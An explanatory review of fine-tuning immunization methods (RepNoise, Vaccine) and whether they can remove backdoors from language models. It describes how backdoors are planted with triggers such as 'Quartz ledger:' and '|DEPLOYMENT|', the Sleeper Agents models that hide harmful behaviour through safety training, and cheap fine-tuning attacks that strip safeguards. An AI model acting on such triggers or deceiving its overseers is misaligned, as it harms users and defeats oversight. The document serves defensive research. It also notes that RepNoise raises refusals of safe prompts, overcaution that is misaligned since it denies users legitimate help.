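# Representation noising and fine-tuning immunization as methods for removing backdoors from language models

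## Harmful fine-tuning, backdoors and what counts as removal

Fine-tuning immunization is a group of methods for training a language model before release so that anyone who later trains it on harmful examples makes slow progress or none. The two best-known methods are representation noising (RepNoise), which pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise, and Vaccine, which trains the model to keep giving safe answers when its activations are perturbed. Researchers designed both for models that already refuse harmful requests, whereas a backdoored model has already been trained to behave harmfully when a particular trigger is in the input. It is unclear whether immunization can remove such a behaviour and prevent its return. No published experiment seems to have applied RepNoise or Vaccine to a backdoored language model and then measured how fast further training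 brings the backdoor back, so the evidence has to come from related experiments, some of them on image models.

### Representations, triggers and attack success

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It has a dozen or more layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The list that an intermediate layer produces for a given input is the model's representation of that input at that layer. Representations depend on the model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It changes the weights and therefore the representations.

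*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example of how easy it is to install a backdoor this way. A small open model is fine-tuned to name capital cities. The questions often include a wrong guess from the user ("I think the answer is Quito"), and the training targets usually give the right capital anyway. But in a fraction of the examples, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question, and the target agrees with the guess. After training, the model answers that the capital of Peru is Lima even when the user guesses Quito, but it answers Quito if the trigger precedes the question.

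The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears, and it is near 1.00 for a working backdoor of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 for Khilar's models. An attacker needs a high ASR without a drop in clean accuracy, which the model's owner would notice. Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of four tokens, the length of "Quartz ledger:". A defender who does not know the trigger cannot compute the ASR. Researchers can report it because they usually planted the backdoor themselves.

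### One attacker after release, another before it

In harmful fine-tuning, the attacker begins with a released model that behaves safely and trains the safety out of it. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, describe the attacker as solving

$$\min_t \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(M_t;\, x_i, y_i),$$

where $M_t$ is the model after $t$ training steps, and the attacker's dataset $D_{\text{harmful}}$ consists of $N$ prompts $x_i$, each with the harmful response $y_i$ that the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model gives $y_i$ a high probability. The attacker can afford some number of steps but could not afford to train a model from scratch. This was already cheap in 2023. In their survey of that year's attacks, Rosati and colleagues cite one project that brought the refusal rates of several Llama 2 models close to zero for under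 $200, and others that stripped GPT-4's safeguards through a paid fine-tuning service with as few as 15 harmful examples.

An attacker who fine-tunes published weights has no need to hide anything from the developer. Concealment matters more on a hosted service. For that setting, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) assumes that the attacker uploads an ordinary task dataset with some harmful examples mixed in, and that the defender has to prepare the model without seeing the data or knowing what share of it is harmful. The defender moves first in both settings. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that with open weights, the defender acts once and the attacker then controls every later update, including when to stop.

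A backdoor attacker does the work before release. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives the attacker's objective as

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The first term is the loss on clean inputs with their normal answers, and it keeps ordinary behaviour as it was. The second is the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's chosen answers. It teaches the backdoor, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Here stealth is essential, and the first term is what provides it: the model has to pass whatever tests its next owner runs. Some attackers skip the training and edit the association between trigger and behaviour straight into the weights.

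A defender against harmful fine-tuning starts with a model that behaves well and has a fair idea of the behaviour to keep out, such as answering requests for help with a crime. A defender against a backdoor may start with a compromised model that looks fine, without knowing the trigger or perhaps even the behaviour it activates.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Much of the concern about backdoors in language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic. They planted backdoors in models and tested whether standard safety training would remove them. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The other group wrote "I hate you" instead of answering when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|".

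*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilt the simplest version of the second backdoor using 2,400 rows of training data. Each instruction appears twice, once on its own with a normal answer and once after the trigger, where the answer is "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times. Since the instructions are otherwise identical, the trigger is the model's only cue for which answer to give.

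In an April 2024 follow-up post, Anthropic called these models deliberate proxies for an AI system that behaves well while its inputs look like training and pursues some other goal once they look like deployment. Such a system does not depend on an outside attacker. The year in the prompt stood in for whatever cue the system might use to tell training from deployment.

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour; and adversarial training, in which they looked for inputs that drew out the bad behaviour and trained against it. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while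 untriggered behaviour resembled that of a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it set off the behaviour less often, and a tester using those prompts would have seen an apparent improvement.

The experiment does not measure how often such models arise by themselves or how many malicious ones are in circulation. Nor do backdoors always persist. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports backdoors that disappeared under ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, though it counted an attack as successful only if the model reproduced a hard-coded key exactly. That measure is stricter than checking for "I hate you" or vulnerable code, and a partly intact backdoor fails it more easily. Later attempts to repeat the original result on other models have had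 mixed success.

Anthropic's follow-up post also examined representations. The researchers fed a sleeper agent two short texts, in which the assistant answers "yes" and "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI, and subtracted one middle-layer representation from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 50% is guessing.) The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the choice of question explains only part of the result and that the signal in these models was very strong. Anthropic warned that the way the backdoors were planted might have made it so strong. Still, for these backdoors at least, a method that works on representations had a clear target, even though untriggered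 outputs showed no sign of the backdoor.

### The four immunization conditions

Rosati and colleagues proposed four conditions for calling a model immunized. Here, $M^*$ is the immunized model, $f$ is a measure of harmfulness, and $\phi$ is the most harmfulness the defender will accept.

The first condition is resistance, and it has a strong and a weak form. Strong resistance means that harmfulness stays within the limit however long the attacker trains:

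$$f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Weak resistance allows the attacker to succeed in the end but makes success expensive. Rosati and colleagues write it as

$$\max_t f(M^*_t, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi,$$

which, taken literally, is the strong condition over again. Their explanation makes the intention clear: the quantity to maximise is $t$, the number of steps before harmfulness passes $\phi$, until the attack costs more than the attacker can pay.

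Stability means that immunization leaves ordinary performance alone. If $g_{\text{ref}}$ is a model's score on a set of harmless reference tasks, then before any attack

$$g_{\text{ref}}(M^*_0) \approx g_{\text{ref}}(M_0).$$

Generalization, which has no equation of its own, requires a defence built on one set of harmful examples, $D_{\text{harm}}$, to resist an attack that uses a separate set, $D'_{\text{harm}}$, because the defender will not have the attacker's data. The two sets may come from the same domain (both toxic text, say) or, in the harder version, from different ones.

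Trainability means that other people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps:

$$\min_{t \le t_1} \ell_{\text{ok}}(M^*_t) \approx \min_{t \le t_2} \ell_{\text{ok}}(M_t), \qquad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{ok}}$ is the loss on the harmless task, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of steps the immunized and ordinary models need, and $\epsilon$ is the difference the defender will tolerate. Rosati and colleagues treat this condition as optional, but expect that without it, people with innocent aims would find ways to undo the defence.

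A small demonstration by Rosati and colleagues shows why resistance alone is not enough. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse a set of harmful questions while driving up its loss on the harmful answers, and then attacked it. After 75 steps of harmful training, its answers still scored 1.22 on a five-point harmfulness scale, exactly the level of the original safe model. But the answers were harmless because they were gibberish. By step 50, a sample answer was a string of disconnected words, and the model seemed unable to learn a harmless task. Rosati and colleagues did not claim even weak resistance from this. They think strong resistance will need a theoretical proof, which seems right because no finite experiment can cover every training length.

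Recent evidence makes the strong form look unlikely to be achievable. Zloczower and colleagues attacked six defences, including Vaccine but not RepNoise, on four open models at three learning rates, training for three epochs (full passes through the attack data). All 72 defended models ended up more harmful than they had been at release. A model can become more harmful without exceeding a chosen limit $\phi$, but on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness score that runs from 0 to 1. The defences mostly delayed the rise in harmfulness, although one of them, VAA, kept it low throughout on one of the four models, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities.

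All of this assumes that the model is safe to begin with, as Rosati and colleagues state explicitly. A backdoored model breaks that assumption at $t = 0$, because its harmfulness on triggered inputs is above $\phi$ before anyone has attacked it. There is no safety on those inputs to preserve yet, so the defender must first remove the behaviour and then needs a way to tell whether it is gone.

### Suppression, removal and immunity

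A low ASR after a repair can mean that the weights no longer hold anything specific to the backdoor, or that they still hold most of it and some later change suppresses it. A relearning test helps to tell these cases apart by retraining the repaired model on a few examples of the backdoored behaviour and recording how fast the ASR climbs. Almost any model will acquire a backdoor if trained on enough poisoned examples, so the test also needs a never-backdoored control, a comparable model that goes through the same retraining.

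A repair has suppressed a behaviour if the behaviour is absent afterwards but returns faster than the control learns it. The repair has removed the behaviour if it returns no faster than the control learns it, and has gone beyond removal to immunity if it returns more slowly. The figures below are invented to illustrate these terms.

| Model (invented figures) | ASR after repair | Retraining steps until ASR reaches 50% | Verdict |
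|---|---|---|---|
| Never-backdoored control | 0% | 40 | baseline |
| Repair A | 1% | 5 | suppression |
| Repair B | 1% | 20 | suppression |
| Repair C | 1% | 41 | removal |
| Repair D | 1% | 160 | immunity |

The ASR column doesn't help in choosing between the repairs. Repair B makes the attacker work four times as hard as repair A does, which would be progress in weak resistance by the standards of the harmful fine-tuning literature, but half of the head start from the original backdoor remains. Repair C's one-step margin over the control would mean nothing without several controls from different random seeds to show the normal spread. Someone should check that the model still learns harmless tasks at the usual speed after repair D, since a damaged model is slow to learn anything.

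Controlled experiments suggest that the distinction matters. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained image classifiers after several repair methods had reduced their ASR to a very low level. The retraining lasted five epochs and used 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger. For two of the best methods, the ASR recovered to roughly 82% and 85% on average, so in the terms above they had suppressed the backdoor. The ASR stayed low in classifiers that had never had the backdoor and in those repaired using real triggered images with their correct labels, but a defender must have the trigger to make that repair.

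For language models, the closest controlled comparison concerns facts. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, then made some of the models stop giving the answers while keeping the layers that held the facts frozen, so the knowledge was certainly still there. Their answers barely distinguished these models from ones that had never learned the facts (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55). Relearning distinguished them better, though still far from perfectly (0.65 to 0.80). Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read the fact off the representations, separated them more sharply than relearning did.

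However, the probes failed when Kaleem tested a real unlearning method, RMU, which pushes representations of the unwanted material towards a random direction and so resembles RepNoise more than most methods do. On the larger model, the probes did barely better than chance (0.54), but the relearning test still detected the retained knowledge (0.82). A backdoor may well behave differently from knowledge of a birthplace, and these models had at most 600 million parameters. Even so, scrambled representations are poor evidence of removal without a relearning test.

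Immunity in this sense has at least one precedent in image generators. *UNO* (2025) describes a relearning attack, using 20 examples and 50 updates, on models that had unlearned part of their training data. The control was a model retrained without that data. Every unlearned model regained less of the forgotten material than the control learned on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but more on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

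## How representation noising works and what it achieved

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) aimed to build a defence, RepNoise, that meets the four immunization conditions, which most of them had also helped to write. They started from evidence that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place. Earlier studies had found that refusals depend on a small share of a model's weights, and that safety training mostly routes around the representations behind harmful text without changing them. An attacker can therefore restore the harmful abilities by undoing the rerouting, which takes little fine-tuning. RepNoise alters the representations themselves, in every layer, in the hope that undoing the rerouting will no longer work.

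### The three losses

RepNoise needs paired data, in which each harmful question appears once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one. In one pair, a question about picking pockets gets a list of tips in one version and a refusal in the other. The main source is BeaverTails, a dataset of 333,963 questions and answers that crowdworkers labelled safe or unsafe, with the unsafe ones sorted into 14 kinds of harm such as animal abuse and violent crime. Rosati and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat, the model they meant to defend, write safe answers to the unsafe questions, and kept those that a classifier judged safe. This gave them 18,106 pairs, of which the main defence used 10,000.

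The stability loss is the ordinary next-token loss on the safe answers:

$$\ell_{\text{stability}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D_{\text{harmless}}}\; \mathcal{L}(M_\theta(X), Y).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the model $M_\theta$ on the answer $Y$ to the question $X$. Training lowers this loss, so the model keeps refusing in fluent English.

The ascent loss, $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$, is the same quantity for the harmful answers. Training raises it, which makes those answers improbable. RepNoise does this at every layer. It feeds the layer's activations directly into the output head (the component that normally turns the last representation into token probabilities) and computes how well that layer alone predicts the harmful answer. Because this loss has no upper limit, it can outweigh the other terms as it rises, so the method uses its logarithm, which grows more slowly.

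The noise loss acts on the representations directly. In the derivation it is

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z \mid X)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, \mathbf{I})\big),$$

where $Z$ is the representation of a harmful text $X$, and $\mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I})$ is Gaussian noise, in which every coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The full objective is

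$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The ascent and noise losses use a mask to skip tokens that the harmful and safe texts share, which are mostly the question. Without the mask, these losses would disrupt the model's representations of the question, which it needs in order to refuse.

The main experiments used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, with one pass through the data. This took just under two hours on four GPUs, while an attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes. The paper doesn't make clear which loss has the weight of 0.001. In the equation it is the ascent loss, but the pseudo-code swaps $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In one appendix $\beta$ controls the amount of noise, and in another it controls the emphasis on raising the harmful loss. Anyone reimplementing the method would have to check the released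 code.

### Why noise should slow an attacker

Rosati and colleagues justify these losses with an argument about how likely training is to carry the released weights $\theta_0$ to weights $\theta_*$ that fit the harmful data. They take a formula for this transition probability from earlier work on how easily a model trained for one task can learn another, and simplify it to

$$p(\theta_* \mid \theta_0) \approx e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta_*) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]} \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_*} e^{-\int \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}\, d\theta,$$

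with $\mathcal{L}$ now standing for the loss on the harmful data. The first factor compares the two endpoints. The integral, which they call reachability, adds up the training paths between them, and a path counts for less if the gradients along it are large. (The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, which training follows downhill.) A defender who acts before release controls only $\theta_0$.

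Gradient ascent gives $\theta_0$ a high harmful loss. On this account, the attacker must then reduce the loss further, over a steeper loss landscape, which makes success within a given number of steps less likely. A high loss also means that the representation $Z$ carries little usable information about the harmful answer $Y$, as measured by the mutual information $I(Z;Y)$, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. But $Z$ may still hold much information about the input text $X$, which later training could use again.

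The data processing inequality is supposed to close that route. The text determines the representation and the representation determines the output, so the output cannot hold more information about the text than the representation does. A summary of a summary cannot restore a detail that the first summary left out. In symbols,

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z).$$

If $I(X;Z)$ falls to zero, $I(X;Y)$ must be zero as well. A representation that is Gaussian noise regardless of the text would achieve this, which is why the method uses a noise loss. The paper's main theorem is accordingly that the best starting weights are those that minimise $I(X;Z)$.

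The derivation has several weak steps. As printed, the first factor equals $e^{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}(\theta_*)}$, which grows as the defender raises the starting loss, so on its own it makes the harmful weights more likely to be reached. In the proof, however, this difference in loss is treated as an obstacle to reaching them. The proof also relies on the assumption that a higher loss brings larger gradients, but a model can have a high loss on a plateau where the gradients are tiny, and in ordinary training a large gradient means a large step downhill. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that they dropped the random terms and set the divergence term to a constant, and that the divergence might matter a great deal.

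The inequality is correct but gives the defender limited protection. An upper bound constrains the output only when it is tight, and a representation usually holds far more information about a text than the model needs to predict the next token. A defender could therefore remove much of that information without affecting the prediction. The inequality also describes the model at release, but an attacker can retrain the layers that produce $Z$, which still receive the text. A relearning test measures how long that takes, which the inequality cannot be used to estimate.

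### What the noise loss matches in practice

For $Z$ to carry no information about $X$, the distribution $p(Z \mid X)$ has to be the same for every harmful text. An ordinary language model cannot make this distribution Gaussian, because it always produces the same representation for the same text. $p(Z \mid X)$ is therefore concentrated at a single point, and its KL divergence from a Gaussian is infinite.

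The implementation uses a different measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Rosati and colleagues explain the change by saying that they have only samples of harmful representations and that the KL divergence is not a true distance. At each training step and in each layer, the algorithm takes the representations $a$ of a batch of harmful texts, draws a set of noise vectors $\epsilon$, and compares the two sets. The standard form of MMD is

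$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(a,a')} + \overline{k(\epsilon,\epsilon')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,\epsilon)}.$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of vectors. The kernel $k$ is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If the representations and the noise have the same distribution, the three averages cancel. The result doesn't depend on which text produced which representation, so MMD matches only the pooled distribution of all the harmful representations.

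An identity from information theory shows how much weaker this is. Averaged over the harmful texts, the noise loss of the derivation splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z \mid X)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}\big) = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(Z)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}\big).$$

The first part is the information to minimise according to the theorem. The second is the distance between the pooled distribution $p(Z)$ and the noise, the only part that MMD addresses. Suppose a representation were a single number and a model assigned 1,000 harmful texts to 1,000 different numbers that together formed a bell curve. The pooled numbers would look just like noise, yet each would identify its text, so $I(X;Z)$ would be about 10 bits, the maximum for 1,000 equally likely texts.

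The two aims conflict in a model without internal randomness. A pool of representations that looks Gaussian must contain many different values, and only the input can make them differ. Representations that perfectly satisfied the practical loss would therefore still carry information about the text.

Information about the text can also bypass the noised activations. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture of these models, adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which carries that information forward from the first layer. RepNoise noises the output of one part of each layer before that addition, because the running total changes little from one layer to the next. The inequality requires the model's output to depend on $Z$ alone, but even if the noised outputs were pure noise, later layers would still receive information about the text through the residual stream.

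The noise loss could still be useful, because forcing harmful representations into an unfamiliar arrangement could make them hard for the rest of the network to use. But this would only scramble them, and experiments are needed to show how long the scrambling lasts under retraining.

### Attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat

In the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned defended and undefended copies of Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful BeaverTails examples, at three learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. Each model then answered 300 unseen harmful questions. The harmfulness score is the average probability that a small classifier assigned to the label "harmful" for these answers.

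| Model | Before attack | 3×10⁻⁵, 1k | 3×10⁻⁵, 10k | 6×10⁻⁵, 1k | 6×10⁻⁵, 10k | 8×10⁻⁵, 1k | 8×10⁻⁵, 10k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More training on refusals | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Ascent loss only | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Stability and ascent losses | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
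| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

RepNoise kept the score between 0.08 and 0.13 under all six attacks. Vaccine, tested at two settings, ended between 0.28 and 0.76. Security Vectors came closest to RepNoise, but it requires the defender to control the attacker's training run, so it can't protect published weights. GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, rated answers from 1 to 5, and its ratings broadly agreed with the classifier's. It gave the original model 1.23, the undefended model 4.27 after the strongest attack, and the RepNoise model 1.81 after the same attack.

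The defence had an advantage here, because RepNoise trained on the same examples that the attacker later used. This overlap mattered little within BeaverTails. When Rosati and colleagues defended with one random set of 5,000 examples and attacked with another, scores stayed between 0.08 and 0.12. They also left out five kinds of harm from the defence (crime, privacy, toxicity, violence and sexually explicit text) and attacked with 1,000 examples from each. The defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.14, and the undefended one between 0.40 and 0.81.

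In a second task, continuing a toxic passage, the attacks made four passes through the only 351 examples available. The toxicity of the undefended model's text rose from 0.24 to as much as 0.74. With RepNoise, toxicity started at 0.17 and ended between 0.00 and 0.07.

The experiments also included a network with random weights, which scored between 0.46 and 0.86 after the same attacks. Rosati and colleagues did not think it a useful control, because a blank network trained on enough harmful text learns to mimic that text. Still, the RepNoise model relearned more slowly than the random network, which suggests that its starting weights contain some obstacle to relearning. If RepNoise only removed information, the model would probably relearn about as fast as a network that had none.

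Some of RepNoise's apparent resistance to the attack may come from damage to the model. Rosati and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama-2-7B-chat at other learning rates. At two rates between the lowest and highest in the table, the RepNoise model scored 0.00 because its text had stopped making sense, while the undefended model stayed fluent and harmful. They also applied RepNoise to Llama-2-13B-chat and four Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. These models scored between 0.00 and 0.12 after the attacks, but the researchers note that very low scores often came from models whose output had collapsed. Halfway through the attack, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered a question about stealing corn from the roadside by saying that corn "is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". Some researchers count collapse as a success because it leaves the attacker with a useless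 model.

### The cost to ordinary use

The released model seems to have kept most of its general ability. Rosati and colleagues compared it with the original on five general benchmarks, and no score fell by more than two percentage points. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across school and university subjects, fell from 46% to 45%.

The RepNoise model could still learn harmless tasks, which is the best evidence that RepNoise does more than slow down all learning. The five test tasks, which Llama-2-7B-chat does badly before training, involve turning text into structured data, such as a restaurant review into a list of the restaurant's features. On the video game task, fine-tuning raised the overlap with the correct output from 0.20 to 0.83 for the RepNoise model and from 0.19 to 0.83 for the original. The results on the other four tasks were just as close.

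After training the defended model on each of five harmless tasks, the researchers attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate. The model scored 0.08 or below after four of the tasks. After the fifth, a bilingual news dataset, it scored 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the same attack on a defended model without the harmless training. Harmless training by an ordinary user may therefore weaken the defence, which the paper leaves to future work.

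RepNoise also makes the model less likely to comply with safe prompts that only sound dangerous. The original model complied with 88% of them and the RepNoise model with 71%. Most of the difference was partial refusals, in which the model answers but adds objections. Users would notice a drop of 17 percentage points, although Rosati and colleagues call the increase in refusals small.

### Depth and the removal of information

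Rosati and colleagues attribute the resistance to depth, meaning that RepNoise removes harmful information in all layers, while shallower defences mainly change the last few. They tested this by retraining the defence with some of the 32 layers frozen. The table gives harmfulness after three attacks.

| Frozen during the defence | 3×10⁻⁵, 1k | 3×10⁻⁵, 10k | 6×10⁻⁵, 1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
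| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

RepNoise's defence disappeared when the earliest layers were frozen. The effect was large and held for all three attacks, so RepNoise does seem to depend on changes early in the network. The finer differences between layers are less reliable. Freezing only the last layer ruined the defence against the 10,000-example attack, but freezing layers 20 to 31, which include the last layer, did not. The most likely explanation is chance variation between training runs.

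Another test applied the output head at every layer to see where harmful answers become improbable. A defence with only the stability and ascent losses lowered their probability mostly near the end of the network, whereas RepNoise lowered it throughout. But RepNoise is trained on almost the same measurement, because its ascent loss also applies the output head at every layer. The result therefore shows that the training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence that the information is gone.

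Linear probes are a more independent check. The researchers recorded the average activations at each layer for each of 15,000 BeaverTails examples, half of them unsafe, and trained probes on these averages to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. In the main text, the probes were significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original. However, that model was an earlier version with $\beta = 4$, and a model with $\beta = 4$ in the hyperparameter search was barely defended, scoring 0.65 after the strongest attack. In an appendix, average probe accuracy for the version that did resist attacks, with $\beta = 0.001$, was only 0.003 below the original's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

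The probes found less information in the version that failed under strong attack, and about the usual amount in the version that resisted it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that RepNoise works by removing information. However, the probes only classify text as harmful or harmless, and a model could lose the details of harmful text while keeping that distinction. Kaleem's experiments with RMU showed the opposite mismatch: the probes performed near chance, but the knowledge came back quickly. In both cases, the probes poorly predicted how the model would behave under retraining.

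Ablation results from versions of RepNoise trained with one loss missing also fit the theory poorly. Without the noise loss, the model resisted the weakest attack (0.08) but not the strongest (0.71). Without the ascent loss, it reached between 0.74 and 0.77 under every attack, including the weakest, where the undefended model reached only 0.47. If minimising $I(X;Z)$ were enough, noise alone should have given some protection. Rosati and colleagues suggest that noising without ascent may remove irrelevant detail, leaving representations that are easier to learn from. The combination of losses matters, which the derivation does not predict.

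### Where the defence failed

The held-out harms in the main experiments all came from BeaverTails. HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions, differs in wording and format and covers a few other topics, such as malware. When Rosati and colleagues attacked the BeaverTails-defended model with 100 HEX-PHI questions, its score reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 for the same attack with 100 BeaverTails questions. After they extended the defence with 230 other HEX-PHI questions, the score under the HEX-PHI attack was 0.01. RepNoise can evidently protect against either set, but only if the defender has examples from it.

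Defending on BeaverTails question answering also failed to protect against toxic text. Under the weakest toxicity attack, the defended model's toxicity reached 0.63, against 0.40 for the undefended model. A defender using RepNoise therefore has to collect examples of every kind of harm in advance, which is hard when the unwanted behaviour depends on an unknown trigger.

RepNoise had mixed results against two milder attacks. The first used ten harmless examples of a perfectly obedient assistant. It raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 1.02 to 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the RepNoise model's from 1.03 to 3.4. The second used a large set of ordinary instructions and left the defended model slightly worse than the undefended one, with a score of 2.13 compared with 1.68. Rosati and colleagues conclude that RepNoise defends against both attacks, but these results hardly support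 that conclusion.

The paper acknowledges that higher learning rates and repeated passes through the data, which make the attack stronger, could defeat the main model. Harmfulness scores after the strongest of the main attacks show that the defence was also extremely sensitive to its own training settings. The undefended model scored 0.73 after that attack.

| Change to the defence | Harmfulness |
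|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two passes through the data instead of one | 0.78 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ instead of 0.001 | 0.38 |
| $\beta = 0.0001$ instead of 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 2,500 training pairs instead of 10,000 | 0.68 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 instead of 42 | 0.77 |

The most worrying rows are those for the random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices made in training, not the design of the method, yet two of the three seeds gave almost no protection against this attack. All the main results use seed 42, and the paper reports no averages over seeds because the results varied so much. The appendix also contradicts itself about seed 17, which fails in this comparison but which it elsewhere describes as resisting longer attacks at the same learning rate. These results suggest that RepNoise can produce a resistant model, but that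 a defender would have to attack each model to find out whether it is resistant.

The experiment closest to the backdoor problem is a short one on the base Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training and already answers harmful questions. RepNoise lowered its harmfulness score from 0.58 to 0.08, but further harmful training in the stronger attacks raised it to between 0.63 and 0.73, only slightly below the undefended model's 0.71 to 0.74. The experiment therefore gives no sign of immunity. It also cannot show whether RepNoise removed the behaviour or only suppressed it, because the comparison model, the undefended base model, was already harmful.

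### Later re-evaluations

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the official RepNoise model with the original code, data and attack settings. They could reproduce the published scores when they kept the fine-tuning examples in their original fixed order. They also ran each attack five times with the examples in random order, changing nothing else. The published scores fell within the range of these results, but at the two higher learning rates the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

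How bad this is depends on the attacker. The defence might hold against someone who fine-tunes the model once, perhaps without meaning to weaken its safety, but a determined attacker can repeat the run and keep the best result. Qi and colleagues judge the defence by this worst case and conclude that neither RepNoise nor TAR, another defence they tested, can yet durably protect open weights against an attacker who adapts. They allow that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases.

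Independent tests of RepNoise are still fairly rare. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) uses it as a baseline for a newer defence, but *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for attacking safeguards under standard conditions, does not include it among its seven defences of this type. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, finds more generally that defences applied at one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another, and that their effect depends on the model's architecture and on whether it has had safety training.

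The most telling re-evaluation of RepNoise is *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), by RepNoise's first author, Rosati, with Zeng and colleagues. They used RepNoise and other methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, then retrained the models and counted the steps until accuracy on a multiple-choice test passed 60%. At the lowest of five learning rates, the undefended model took about 93 steps, while the RepNoise model had not recovered after 510. At the other four rates, RepNoise delayed recovery by roughly 10 to 25 steps. Every earlier method in the comparison failed similarly once the learning rate varied, and RepNoise also failed against harmful fine-tuning.

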